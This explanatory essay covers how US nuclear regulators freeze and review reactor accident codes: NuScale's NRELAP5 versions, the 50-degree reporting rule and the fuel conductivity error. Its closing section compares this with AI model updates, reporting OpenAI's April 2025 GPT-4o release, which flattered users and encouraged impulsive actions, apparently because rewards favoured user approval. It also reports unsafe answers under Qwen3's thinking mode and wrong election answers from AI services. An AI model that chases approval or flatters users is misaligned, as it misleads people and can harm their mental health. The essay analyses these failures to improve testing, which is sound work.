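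The NRC may audit how a developer carries out its programme, as well as read its description of the programme. In February 2024, it inspected NuScale's design control process and its procedures for developing codes. The staff also reviewed how NuScale had categorised some of the engineering documents and calculations behind its LOCA method. As a result, they proposed a condition that would make the whole method subject to design verification and require any company using it to ensure that the underlying documents meet Appendix B.

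### NuScale's reactor and the first approved version

NuScale's small pressurised-water reactor sits inside a steel containment vessel, which stands in a pool of water. The reactor has no main coolant pumps, because natural circulation moves the water through the core. After a break, valves open between the reactor and the containment. Steam escapes through the vent valves, condenses on the cold containment wall, and returns to the reactor as water through the recirculation valves.

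NuScale designed the plant so that water covers the core throughout any LOCA that the licence has to consider. Its method therefore does not calculate a peak cladding temperature. It uses three other measures:

- **The water level in the reactor.** The level must stay above the top of the fuel. Analysts use the "collapsed" level, which is how high the water would stand without any steam bubbles in it.
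- **The margin to critical heat flux.** Critical heat flux is the rate of heat flow at which steam begins to blanket a fuel rod and the rod's temperature jumps.
- **The peak pressure and temperature in the containment.** Both must stay within the design limits.

NuScale developed its code, NRELAP5, from version 4.1.3 of Idaho's RELAP5-3D, adding models for features such as the reactor's coiled steam generator tubes and the condensation of steam on the containment wall. NuScale first submitted its report on the LOCA method to the NRC in December 2016. Revision 1, submitted in November 2019, compared the code's results with 11 sets of older test data and with newer tests at three facilities (NuScale Power, 2019).

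The NRC staff sent NuScale their safety evaluation of Revision 1 on February 18, 2020 (NRC, *NuScale Power, LLC, Design Certification Application*, 2020). The ACRS endorsed it in a letter the next month (Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, *NuScale Power, LLC, Design Certification Application*, 2020). One of the staff's nine conditions restricted the method to NRELAP5 version 1.4 and Revision 2 of NuScale's plant model, which fixed both the program and the main input deck. According to the NRC's records, NuScale submitted the approved text as Revision 2 of the report in July 2020.

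### A new plant and two new versions

NuScale then redesigned the plant, raising each reactor's heat output from 160 to 250 MWt without changing the number of fuel assemblies or the main dimensions. It also reduced the number of vent valves from three to two and changed the conditions under which the emergency valves open. The old safety evaluation did not cover this design, so in January 2023 NuScale submitted Revision 3 of the report, with NRELAP5 version 1.6.

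The main addition in version 1.6 was NSPN-1, a new correlation for critical heat flux. Most of the other changes were conveniences, minor improvements and corrections. NuScale also began to account for mixing between water in the hottest fuel assembly and water in average ones. Using the new correlation and accounting for mixing made the method more realistic and less conservative.

The NRC concentrated on what had changed since version 1.4. The staff did not examine the field equations in depth, because NRELAP5 shares them with RELAP5-3D and RELAP5/MOD3, which they had already studied in other companies' applications. The review plan allows this if nothing new invalidates the earlier approval. For NuScale, whether that condition held depended as much on the new plant design as on the new code.

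In 2024, NuScale replaced version 1.6 of its code with version 1.7. The company has kept part of the list of changes confidential, but the changes included minor alterations to how the code applies NSPN-1 and a change to the critical flow model, which calculates the greatest rate at which water or steam can escape through a break. Once the flow reaches that rate, lowering the pressure outside the break cannot increase it. The model is important in analyzing any LOCA because it helps determine how fast the simulated reactor loses water.

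NuScale gave the NRC an assessment of the change and the new version's documentation. It compared the two versions on several LOCAs, on accidents in which a reactor valve opens by mistake, and on separate effects tests. The differences in results were those expected from a slight increase in flow through the break. The staff reviewed these comparisons, audited others, and accepted the new version.

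NuScale had also revised the input deck for the new plant, from Revision 2 to Revision 5, and it gave the staff a list of the changes in geometry. The combinations that the NRC considered were:

| Stage of the review | NRELAP5 version | Input deck for the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Revision 1, evaluated in February 2020 | 1.4 | Revision 2, for the 160 MWt design |
| Revision 3, submitted in January 2023 | 1.6 | Revision 2, for the 250 MWt design |
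| Revision 3, draft evaluation of January 2025 | 1.7 | Revision 5, for the 250 MWt design |

Two different decks are labeled "Revision 2", so an analyst needs the deck's full name as well as its revision number to repeat a calculation.

### How much the comparisons prove

Comparing two versions of a code shows how much the answer has changed, but engineers need measurements to tell which answer is closer to reality. The separate effects tests were therefore an important part of NuScale's case, because they allow a direct check of the new version against an experiment.

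The accident calculations were necessary too, because a slightly higher break flow can change the timing of events in an accident. In the new design, the emergency valves open when the water in the reactor falls to a set level. If nothing has opened them sooner, they open eight hours after the reactor shuts down. For a very small leak, version 1.6 might calculate that the water stops falling one centimetre above the set level, while version 1.7, with slightly more flow, calculates that the water reaches it. The valves would then open hours earlier in the version 1.7 calculation, even though the two versions calculated almost the same break flow.

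Valve timing can affect the safety result. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards noted in 2020 that NuScale, while analysing the earlier design, had found that the peak containment pressure rose if the valves opened at staggered times.

Whether a difference between versions is small enough to accept depends on the margin. In their draft evaluation, the staff approve a limit of 1.20 for NSPN-1, so the critical heat flux must be at least 1.20 times the actual heat flux. If version 1.6 had given a ratio of 2.00 for some accident and version 1.7 reduced it by 3%, the new ratio of 1.94 would still be well above the limit. If the first ratio had been 1.22, the same 3% would reduce it to 1.18, and the plant would not meet the limit. A developer therefore has to include the accidents closest to the limits when it compares versions.

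Each review of NRELAP5 also relies on earlier ones. Confidence in version 1.7 depends partly on the reviews of version 1.4 and of other companies' versions of RELAP5. This is sensible, since repeating every review would use up experts' time on equations that have not changed. But several small changes, each acceptable compared with the version before, can add up to a large one. Comparing a new version with measurements, or with the last fully assessed version, guards against this better than comparing it only with the version before it.

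### What the NRC tied its approval to

The staff released its draft evaluation of Revision 3 to support the ACRS's review and marked it as not an official agency position. NRC's *NuScale SDAA Advanced Safety Evaluation Reports* (2025) dates the draft January 7, 2025. The fourth of the draft's thirteen conditions restricts the method to NRELAP5 version 1.7 with Revision 5 of the input deck, unless NuScale makes changes through a process that the NRC has specifically approved.

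The fourth condition is stricter about the program than about the input deck. NuScale may use a later deck if it shows that the results are essentially the same or conservative. It may also use a deck that differs only in physical or process data about the plant, if it made those changes through an established control process. This flexibility is practical because plant details change as engineers finish the design, and a new pipe length does not alter the program's equations.

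However, a change can be conservative for one measure and not for another. NuScale's containment analysis assumes a smaller free volume than the real one, because the same steam produces a higher pressure in a smaller space. But a smaller containment also holds less of the escaped water, which would tend to leave more in the reactor and make the calculated water level look safer. A new input deck therefore has to pass for all three measures.

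The NRC's approval of version 1.7 for LOCAs does not extend to other accidents, such as the ejection of a control rod, or to the long cooling period that follows a LOCA. Another condition links the LOCA method to Revision 4 of NuScale's report on accidents other than LOCAs. If NuScale changes that report, an applicant has to assess the effect on the LOCA method. The draft is inconsistent about the version, however, because the staff cite Revision 5 elsewhere.

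The latest approved edition of the LOCA report is Revision 5. On May 30, 2025, the NRC released *Staff* (2025), its staff's verification form for the approved text. The listing doesn't include a code version, so the link to version 1.7 comes from the January draft on Revision 3, and the final approval could specify a later version.

### Errors found during a long review

Freezing a code causes a problem if the developer finds an error before the review ends. NuScale's original report was under review for just over three years before the safety evaluation of February 2020, and Mitsubishi's review took almost six. Engineers continue to use and test a code during that time. If they keep the frozen version, the NRC may approve a program with a known fault. If they correct the fault, the test comparisons no longer come from the version under review, and repeating them all takes time, which could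 tempt a developer to put off the correction.

The quality assurance programme requires procedures for identifying and correcting errors, which makes the error harder to ignore. The NRC can then use the exception to the single-version rule, together with the graded approach. It advises its reviewers that a small change to a well-tested model, such as a corrected equation for heat transfer or drag, may not need a full review. The developer repeats a group of tests that involve the changed model, and may have to repeat another group to check that the change has not affected the rest of the code. The developer also has to work out how the correction affects the analysis that a plant's current licence relies on.

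For a change to the critical flow model, the first group would include tests like the two critical flow tests from the Marviken facility that NuScale had used in Revision 1. The second could include steady tests of heat transfer in the steam generator, in which no water escapes through a break. The code's results for the second group should stay the same. If they change, the new code has an unintended side effect.

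A more fundamental change needs much more work. The NRC's example is a code that switches from treating steam and water largely as a mixture in thermal equilibrium to using separate equations for each, with different temperatures. This affects almost every calculation, so repeating a few tests would not be enough.

This approach is reasonable, but the developer chooses which tests to repeat partly by judging what the code change could affect, and the NRC has a single-version rule because such judgements can be wrong. When enough computing time is available, it is safer to rerun the whole assessment matrix automatically and have engineers examine every result that changes. They would still have to decide whether each difference matters, but they would not have to predict which tests the code change could affect.

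The freeze also makes corrections easier to review. Because version 1.6 was fixed and documented, NuScale could run it beside version 1.7 and show the NRC what had changed. If the program had changed every week, they would have had no stable version for comparison.

When a correction would come too late to repeat the tests, the developer can also keep the frozen version and add an allowance for the error. If a fault makes the calculated cladding temperature 15 °F too low, the analyst can add 15 °F to the result, much as CSAU adds a separate bias. This works only if the developer can reliably estimate the effect for every accident that matters. Under its regulations, the NRC also relies on such estimates when a company finds an error after approval.

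## Changes after approval: the 50-degree rule and the fuel conductivity error

An evaluation model can stay in use for decades after the NRC approves it. In that time, engineers find errors in it, improve parts of it and apply it to new fuel. The NRC allows changes to an approved model, but companies must estimate the effect of each change and report it. For LOCA models, 10 CFR 50.46(a)(3) sets this requirement.

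### The 50-degree rule

A company must estimate how each change to its evaluation model, and each error it finds in the model or in how it applied the model, affects the peak cladding temperature in the limiting accident, the one with the worst calculated result. Under the eCFR text, a change or error is significant if it moves that temperature by more than 50 °F (28 °C) from the result of the last acceptable model. Smaller changes and errors are significant together if the absolute values of their temperature effects add up to more than 50 °F, so increases and decreases do not cancel out.

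| Effect on the calculated result | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Temperature changes by 50 °F or less in total | Report to the NRC at least once a year |
| Temperature changes by more than 50 °F, at once or in total | Report within 30 days and propose a schedule for reanalysis or other action |
| Result no longer meets the acceptance criteria, such as the 2,200 °F limit | Report it as an event and propose immediate steps to comply |

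The last row applies to a change of any size. If a plant's calculated temperature is 2,190 °F and an error adds 15 °F, the plant no longer complies.

Crossing the 50 °F threshold does not cancel the model's approval or shut the plant down. The NRC explained in the Federal Register in 1988 that a company must report the problem but need do nothing else until the agency has judged how serious it is. The staff then normally has 60 days to set the schedule for reanalysis. A minor error does not by itself require a new analysis, but the company must correct it, along with any earlier errors, in its next calculation.

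Until 1988 the regulations had no explicit requirements for reporting errors, and the NRC took its definition of a significant change, 20 °F, from Appendix K. Several companies wanted the new threshold to be 100 °F. The NRC chose 50 °F based on the errors companies had typically reported, and acknowledged that the figure was "largely judgmental". Companies also questioned the need to report trivial errors. The NRC replied that even a small change is a departure from the model it reviewed, and that it needed to check whether it agreed with the company about how important the change was. It cannot do this if a change goes unreported, as happened with Maine Yankee's changes to RELAP5YA.

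Plants still file these reports routinely. In March 2026, the Callaway plant reported changes to evaluation models from two suppliers, Westinghouse and Framatome, according to NRC's *Callaway, Unit 1, 10 CFR 50.46 Annual Report* (2026).

### Why opposite changes do not cancel

Suppose a company finds that its code overestimates how well steam cools the fuel, and the correction raises the calculated temperature by 30 °F. Later it corrects a table of fuel properties, which lowers the temperature by 25 °F. The net change is only +5 °F, but the rule counts

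|+30| + |−25| = 55 °F,

so the company has to report within 30 days.

During the 1988 rulemaking, one commenter asked the NRC to count the cumulative effect of several errors and corrections, and others wanted to report only significant changes that made the result worse. The NRC refused both requests. If companies could subtract one change from another, errors of +200 °F and −180 °F would count as only 20 °F, and the NRC would not hear promptly about either. The agency wrote in the Federal Register that a major error in either direction "raises potential questions about the adequacy of the evaluation model as a whole". This is reasonable, since a model that had two large unnoticed errors may well contain others.

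Opposite changes may also cancel in one accident and not in another. Suppose the two corrections above have these effects on two break sizes:

| | Before | Steam cooling | Fuel properties | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break A | 1,900 °F | +30 °F | −25 °F | 1,905 °F |
| Break B | 1,870 °F | +60 °F | −5 °F | 1,925 °F |

Break A was the limiting case, and its calculated temperature has hardly changed. But break B is now the limiting case, so the plant's highest calculated temperature has risen by 25 °F. A company that looked only at the net change for break A would miss this increase.

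The NRC does use a net figure elsewhere in the same rule. Companies could keep using the Dougall-Rohsenow correlation, which can overstate cooling, in their old models until other changes had lowered the calculated temperature by a net 50 °F. The direction of each change mattered because the NRC wanted the models to stay conservative enough to cover this known defect.

The 50-degree rule defines significance only by cladding temperature, so it is a poor fit for a method like NuScale's, which does not calculate that temperature.

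### How much of the assessment to repeat

The 50-degree rule determines how soon a company must report a change, but not how much testing the changed model needs. Regulatory Guide 1.203 and the matching section of the NRC's review plan use the graded approach to determine the amount of testing, based on four attributes of the change.

**Novelty.** A small correction to a well-tested model may need only two partial reruns of the assessment matrix, one for the phenomena it affects and one to catch side effects elsewhere. The developer has to reconsider scaling only for new equations that come from reduced-scale tests.

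How much assessment a model change needs depends partly on the complexity of the event being modelled. If a pump stops in a pressurised-water reactor, the result may depend on only a few things, such as the pump's inertia and the friction of liquid water against the pipes. Measurements from full-size plants may then be enough to test the model, in which case no scaling analysis is needed. A large-break LOCA involves many more processes over a wide range of conditions, so a change to a model of one needs much more assessment.

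**Degree of conservatism.** A developer may do less if the model has a large, documented margin of conservatism, or if the new version gives more conservative results than the old one. The developer has to quantify the margin for the whole model and the particular application.

Most changes to a plant's equipment or operations keep it within the range for which the model is valid and need no further assessment. Exceptions include new fuel bundle designs, a higher peak power per unit length of fuel rod, and a different signal for shutting down the reactor. For example, if a plant that used to shut down on low pressure will now shut down on low water level, the code has to predict the water level accurately at that moment, and perhaps nobody has checked that it can.

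The graded approach saves effort, but it relies on developers noticing that a change has taken the plant outside the model's tested range. This is harder when the change is gradual, as it was with fuel conductivity.

### Changing the plant and changing the model

Plant owners replace equipment and revise procedures throughout a plant's life. Under 10 CFR 50.59, they may make some of these changes without the NRC's prior approval. The starting point is the final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and its accident analyses. The owner must keep this report up to date.

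According to eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the owner must obtain a licence amendment first if the change affects the technical specifications in the licence, or if it would do any of the following:

- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident, the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions, or the consequences of either;
- make possible a new type of accident, or an equipment malfunction with a new result;
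- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material, such as the cladding;
- depart from a method of evaluation described in the safety analysis report.

An owner who changes any element of a method departs from it, unless the results are "conservative or essentially the same". Switching to another method is also a departure, unless the NRC has approved that method for the intended application. The NRC's draft condition on NuScale's later input decks uses nearly the same test.

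Suppose the described method gives a peak containment pressure of 50 pounds per square inch (psi), and the limit is 55. A change in the method that raises the result to 52 is conservative, so the owner may make it. A change that lowers the result to 45 needs the NRC's approval, even if 45 is closer to the truth, because it adds 5 psi of apparent margin that the owner could use to justify a later change to the plant.

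The owner must keep a written evaluation of each change it makes under 50.59 and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. Section 50.59 does not apply where another regulation sets more specific criteria, as 10 CFR 50.46 does for LOCA models.

Unlike installing a new pump, correcting an equation changes only the prediction, not what would happen in an accident. A commenter on the 1988 rule asked about plant changes that altered the LOCA model's inputs and that the owner already had to report under 50.59. The commenter wanted to know whether these would count as changes in the model's "application". The NRC answered that it had included the word to cover cases where companies used a model beyond its intended range.

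Owners sometimes change both at once, and then one change can hide the other. Suppose an owner installs an emergency pump that delivers less water, and corrects an error in its code at the same time:

| Pump | Model | Peak cladding temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 1,900 °F |
| Old | Corrected | 1,840 °F |
| New | Corrected | 1,890 °F |

The middle row shows that the new pump raises the temperature by 50 °F. Without that row, the correction to the code would hide the increase, and the plant would appear slightly safer. An owner therefore needs to run the corrected model on the old plant before using it to assess the plant with the new pump.

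### A burnup effect missing from approved codes

The fuel conductivity error arose in unchanged codes as plants used their fuel for longer.

Uranium oxide conducts heat poorly, so the centre of a working fuel pellet is much hotter than its surface. If a pellet produces heat evenly, the difference is

*T*<sub>centre</sub> − *T*<sub>surface</sub> = *P* / (4πλ),

where *P* is the power per metre of fuel rod and λ is the pellet's thermal conductivity. At 20,000 watts per metre and a conductivity of 3 watts per metre per degree, the centre is about 530 °C hotter than the surface. If the conductivity falls by a quarter, the difference grows to about 710 °C, although the rod produces no more power.

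A hotter pellet also stores more heat. When a large break drains the reactor, that heat spreads outwards into the cladding. A LOCA calculation that starts with too low a pellet temperature can therefore underestimate the peak cladding temperature.

Conductivity falls with burnup, the energy the fuel has produced per tonne of uranium. Radiation damages the fuel, fission products build up in it, and the pellets crack. Engineers calculate such effects with fuel performance codes, which follow a rod's temperature, gas pressure and dimensions through its life. The LOCA calculation takes the fuel's condition at the start of the accident from such a code.

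Paul Clifford of the NRC's staff told two ACRS subcommittees in February 2013 that the older codes left out the loss of conductivity because the test data were inconclusive when the NRC approved the codes (transcript in NRC, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Thermal Hydraulic Phenomena Subcommittee*, 2013). The best evidence came from the Halden research reactor in Norway, where researchers measured temperatures at the centre of fuel rods while the reactor was running. Before 1990 their data reached burnups of only about 40 gigawatt-days per tonne. Measurements at higher burnup during the 1990s showed that the effect was real.

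Meanwhile, plants were using fuel more intensively. By the mid-1990s, power reactors were reaching burnups twice as high as expected when the government wrote the LOCA rules, according to an NRC research letter. The agency eventually allowed burnups of up to 62 gigawatt-days per tonne. Clifford said one could argue that it should not have gone that high when its data stopped at 40.

The older codes could still match some of the data at high burnup. Fission produces gases such as xenon, and some of this gas escapes from the pellets into the gap inside the cladding. Engineers can measure how much has escaped by puncturing a used rod. The amount depends on the pellet's temperature and on how easily gas moves through the pellet, which nobody can readily measure. If a code calculated too low a temperature, its developers could still match the measured gas by assuming that it moved through the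 pellet more easily than it really did.

Committee member Sam Armijo asked whether the codes therefore already included the loss of conductivity indirectly. Clifford replied that the gas release could be right, but the fuel temperature would be too low, which would affect other calculations. Another member, Joy Rempe, pointed out that the heat stored in the fuel was one of these. When the developers of FRAPCON, the NRC's own fuel code, added this loss of conductivity, they had to readjust four or five constants in its gas model.

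This was a compensating error of the kind the review plan warns against. Temperature measurements from Halden revealed the error that the gas measurements had hidden. The tuning was not necessarily careless, because the developers of the oldest codes had no temperature data from fuel at high burnup. But the companies and the NRC were slow to act on the data once they existed.

### The notices and the remedy

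The NRC issued its first information notice on the problem on October 8, 2009. In December 2011, Westinghouse told the agency that the effect could raise the peak cladding temperature at one plant by more than 100 °F, twice the threshold for a significant error. On December 13, the NRC issued another notice, listed in its *Information Notices*, about the effect on realistic LOCA models. The agency warned that the error could push the calculated temperature at a number of plants over the 2,200 °F limit. The NRC also lists a supplement to the 2009 notice, dated October 2012.

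On February 17, 2012, the NRC announced that it was requesting information from the operators of 11 reactors at seven sites. For each reactor, the operator had used Westinghouse's models and reported a peak cladding temperature above 2,000 °F, so an increase of the size Westinghouse had found could bring the temperature close to the limit. The agency gave the operators until March 19 to respond and sent copies of the request to another 23 plants that used the same models. If the answers did not show that a plant met the regulations, the staff would recommend restricting its operation. Eric Leeds, who directed the NRC's reactor office, said Westinghouse needed to do more to account for the effect in its fuel codes.

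A year later the NRC had received 50 to 60 reports. Chris Jackson of its staff told the subcommittees that the estimated effects ranged from little or none to 200 or 300 degrees. This spread is a good reason to estimate the effect plant by plant. Jackson said he would not order a plant to act before 2016 or 2017 for an increase of 20 degrees, but might take much stronger action for an increase of 200 degrees.

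The remedy also varied. Suppliers checked each calculation and found that some remained conservative despite the error. For others, they added an allowance, called a penalty factor, to the result. By February 2013, General Electric and Westinghouse had introduced new codes for boiling-water reactors, but Westinghouse's customers with pressurised-water reactors were still waiting for a permanent replacement.

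In March 2014, Westinghouse sent the NRC answers to four questions about the effect in its FULL SPECTRUM LOCA method and revised eight sections of the method's report (Westinghouse, 2014). The questions covered the conductivity itself, the heat stored in the fuel at the start of an accident, and the treatment of burnup. The NRC later approved PAD5, a Westinghouse fuel code that includes the effect.

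Clifford said the root cause was the continued use of old codes "well beyond their range of applicability", combined with permission to use fuel more aggressively. He added that the NRC finds it difficult to withdraw an approval. Plants name the codes in their technical specifications and use them for every new load of fuel, and the agency's own rules restrict it from imposing new requirements on existing plants.

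The case also shows a gap in the 50-degree rule. The rule requires a company to report errors it discovers, but not to look for errors in an approved model. Because nobody had changed the codes, there was no new version to trigger new tests. Extending the burnup limit changed how plants operated and should have prompted new tests, but the older codes came to be used at high burnup without data to support them.

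### Rechecking an approved code

The NRC tried to close this gap when it approved PRIME, a newer fuel code from General Electric, in about 2010. As a condition of the approval, the supplier must identify any new data every five years and show that the data do not change the code's accuracy or the uncertainties assumed in its safety analyses. Clifford said that if Halden tested a new rod, for example, the supplier would have to simulate the test with PRIME and compare the results. The staff planned to put a similar condition on future approvals.

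Members of the subcommittees disagreed about the idea, according to the NRC's transcript. Armijo feared "perpetual requalification" and large numbers of trivial reports, since the amount of data always grows. Wallis, by then a consultant to the committee, thought the condition might discourage research because every discovery would create more work. William Shack, another member, replied that companies would look into surprising data anyway, and that most of the letters would only confirm that the new data agreed with the old.

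Michael Corradini made a more serious objection, that finding a problem every five years would achieve little if developing, approving and adopting a better code still took 10 or 15. Another member, Stephen Schultz, agreed that plants were not moving to new models when the NRC approved them. Clifford said that the staff had asked Westinghouse to submit, along with PAD5, a plan for retiring its old fuel code, PAD4.

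Clifford also described a stricter option, in which approvals would expire after a fixed time. He said international reviewers of the NRC had recommended it. Armijo accepted the principle but wanted a much longer period than five years. Wallis suggested twenty years, and saw an advantage in making each new generation of regulators learn what is in the codes.

The five-year check seems worth its cost. If the NRC had applied it to the fuel codes of the 1980s, suppliers would have had to compare them with the Halden temperatures during the 1990s, long before the first notice. An expiry date twenty years after approval might have come too late to prevent the same delay. Neither measure addresses Corradini's objection about the time it takes to replace a code.

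### The rule revisions of 2025 and 2026

The 50-degree rule did not change in 2025 or the first half of 2026. The eCFR text of July 17, 2026 lists no amendment to 10 CFR 50.46 after 2007. In July 2025 the NRC denied Ralph Meyer's petition, filed three years earlier, to amend that regulation. Section 50.59 was also the same in early July 2026 as at the end of 2024.

In June 2026, the NRC (2026) updated its guidance on plant changes by issuing Regulatory Guide 1.261. The guide accepts a risk-based industry method as an alternative to the criteria in 50.59 for plants whose owners used a related risk-based method to obtain their licences.

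The NRC's large package of proposals of July 2026 would go further. The NRC proposes two changes to 50.59:

- Owners could use calculated risk figures to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents or the likelihood of malfunctions.
- Owners could change their methods of evaluation without the prior review that 50.59 now requires, if they adopt an acceptable programme of verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. Such a programme checks that a code solves its equations correctly, compares its results with experiments, and estimates the remaining error.

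The public had until August 31 to comment, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026), and the package was still not final in late October. The NRC does not list the 50-degree rule among the provisions it would change. As long as more specific regulations take precedence over 50.59, the new freedom to change methods would not by itself replace the reporting requirements for LOCA models.

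The second change could shorten the delay that worried Corradini, because owners would no longer have to wait for the NRC before adopting a better method. It would also make the quality of the owners' own checks more important. In the conductivity case, a comparison with gas measurements alone would have supported the old codes, so an acceptable programme would also need to compare fuel temperatures.

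## What a fixed version means for an AI model: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Companies that change an approved LOCA model must report each change to the NRC. AI companies revise their models much more often, and mostly decide for themselves how much to test them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company published two accounts of the episode, which are detailed enough to compare its process with the nuclear rules.

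### What OpenAI changed

A language model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI starts with a model already trained on a large body of data and shapes its answers through post-training. The model first learns from examples of ideal answers. It then writes its own answers, OpenAI scores them with reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI chooses the signals and how much each one counts.

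OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second and fuller account, explains how the company updates a model. Staff often test many small training changes separately, combine them in one model, and evaluate that model before release. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024. In the April 2025 update, it tried to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and recent data. It also added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

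OpenAI believes that each change looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the case describes AI sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

A simplified example shows how a small change in the rewards can have this effect. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If feedback counts for 20% of the total, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.66. If it counts for 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.69 to 0.68, and training starts to favour flattery.

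OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company called it an early assessment. Neither account reports an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, as engineers once did with the conservative assumptions of Appendix K.

### Testing, release and rollback

Before the release, OpenAI had several kinds of evidence about the new version:

- Offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good.
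- Safety evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users, and also with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, which compares two versions on real users, the small group who tried the new version seemed to like it.
- Some of the expert testers who talked with the model before launch said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style.

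OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to act on the good measurements or on its experts' vague unease. It released the update because the trial users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI recognised that this behaviour could pose a risk to mental health. By Sunday the company could see that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, dated April 29.

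In that account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Three days later it announced broader changes to its process:

- It would add sycophancy tests to its release process.
- Problems of behaviour, such as deception or a bad personality, could now block a release even if the A/B test looked good.
- Expert testers' impressions would count for more.
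- Some updates would first go to volunteers for an "alpha" test.
- OpenAI would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

### Which nuclear rules apply

The missing sycophancy test is like an empty row in an assessment matrix. Under Regulatory Guide 1.203, a developer ranks the important phenomena before choosing the tests, so a reviewer can see if one of them has no test. OpenAI's staff had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, and its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, discourages it. But the company had no test for sycophancy that a new version had to pass.

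Chatbot developers have a harder time ranking phenomena than reactor experts do. Reactor experts can start from the plant's components and the conservation laws and work down to individual processes. Nobody has a comparable way to list everything that might go wrong in conversations with 500 million people, so an AI developer is more likely to leave a phenomenon out of the ranking.

The A/B test had a problem similar to tuning. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training, and its A/B tests use the same kind of feedback to judge a new version. A model trained to win approval will probably do well in a trial that measures approval, whether or not its answers are good. TerraPower reduces this risk by keeping separate matrices for developing closure relations and judging the finished model. Separate data would have helped OpenAI less, because a thumbs-up shows only that a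 user liked an answer, while a thermometer in a test facility measures the temperature that matters.

OpenAI's practice of testing changes separately does not appear to conflict with the NRC's single-version rule, which stops a developer from combining the best results of several versions. OpenAI also evaluated the combined model, and nothing in its accounts suggests it released a different version from the one it tested. Freezing the version would not have prevented the failure, because the tests did not measure the behaviour that went wrong.

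The decision to release the update corresponds to the adequacy decision. The nuclear process also relies on expert judgement, but the NRC's staff can question a developer's conclusion and refuse approval. OpenAI both built the model and decided whether the testers' unease mattered. It had no acceptance criterion for sycophancy that could have settled the question in advance.

OpenAI expected the update's effect to be fairly subtle, so it did not announce it, and its release notes gave too little detail about the changes. This misjudgement shows why the NRC wants to hear about even small changes to a LOCA model. However, the NRC compares each change with a model it has approved, using a temperature threshold, whereas GPT-4o had no approved version and there is no unit for flattery comparable to the degree.

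Configuration control worked better, because OpenAI had kept the previous version intact and could restore it. For a few days, though, the name GPT-4o covered at least three configurations: the old version, the updated version, and the updated weights with Sunday's new system prompt. A user who reported a bad answer would have had to give the time as well as the model's name. NuScale's two different input decks labelled "Revision 2" could cause the same confusion.

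### What would have to be frozen

As the AI newsletter Interconnects pointed out, the April update included a new system prompt as well as new weights. A frozen version of an AI system has to include everything that can change its answers:

| Part | What it includes | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers set by training | Further training, or compression to save memory |
| System prompt | Standing instructions | The company can edit it at any time |
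| Tools | Web search, databases, programs the model can run | New tools, or new content on the websites they search |
| Safeguards | Filters and other checks around the model | A company may apply them in one interface and not another |
| Sampling settings | The randomness of word choice, and the use of step-by-step reasoning | The user or developer selects them |
| Surrounding software | Memory, and the program that feeds the model its tasks | Software updates, or new memories from each conversation |

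Researchers can measure the effect of some parts by keeping the weights fixed. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested four sizes of Qwen3, an open model with a "thinking" mode that makes it reason before it answers. They put harmful requests to each model with the mode off and on, and a second AI model judged the answers. Thinking raised the share of unsafe answers at every size:

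| Model size (billions of weights) | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The differences were statistically significant for the three smaller models. A report that gave only the model's name and size would omit a setting that changed the result by up to nine percentage points.

Some parts of the system are outside the developer's control. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, Anthropic tested its Claude models on more than 600 election questions. Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of them and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. The correctness of those answers depended partly on the websites the models found, which Anthropic could not freeze even if it froze the search tool. Turning search off would make the system more repeatable but probably less accurate, because the weights hold no information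 about an election deadline that changed after training.

An October 2026 test of election answers shows how hard it can be to identify the system under test. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to ask seven AI services common voter questions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reported that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for instance about a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

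An AI company may apply different safeguards or tools on its public website than in its developer interface, which programmers use to connect their own software to the model. A test through one interface may therefore involve a different configuration from the one most voters would use. Recording the interface, safeguards and tools behind each answer would show which results apply to ordinary users.

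The services also changed during the study. In October they cited social media, especially Instagram, much less than before. Gardner identifies the services only by product name, so readers of her summary cannot tell whether new weights, a new search tool or something else caused the change.

### How far results move between versions

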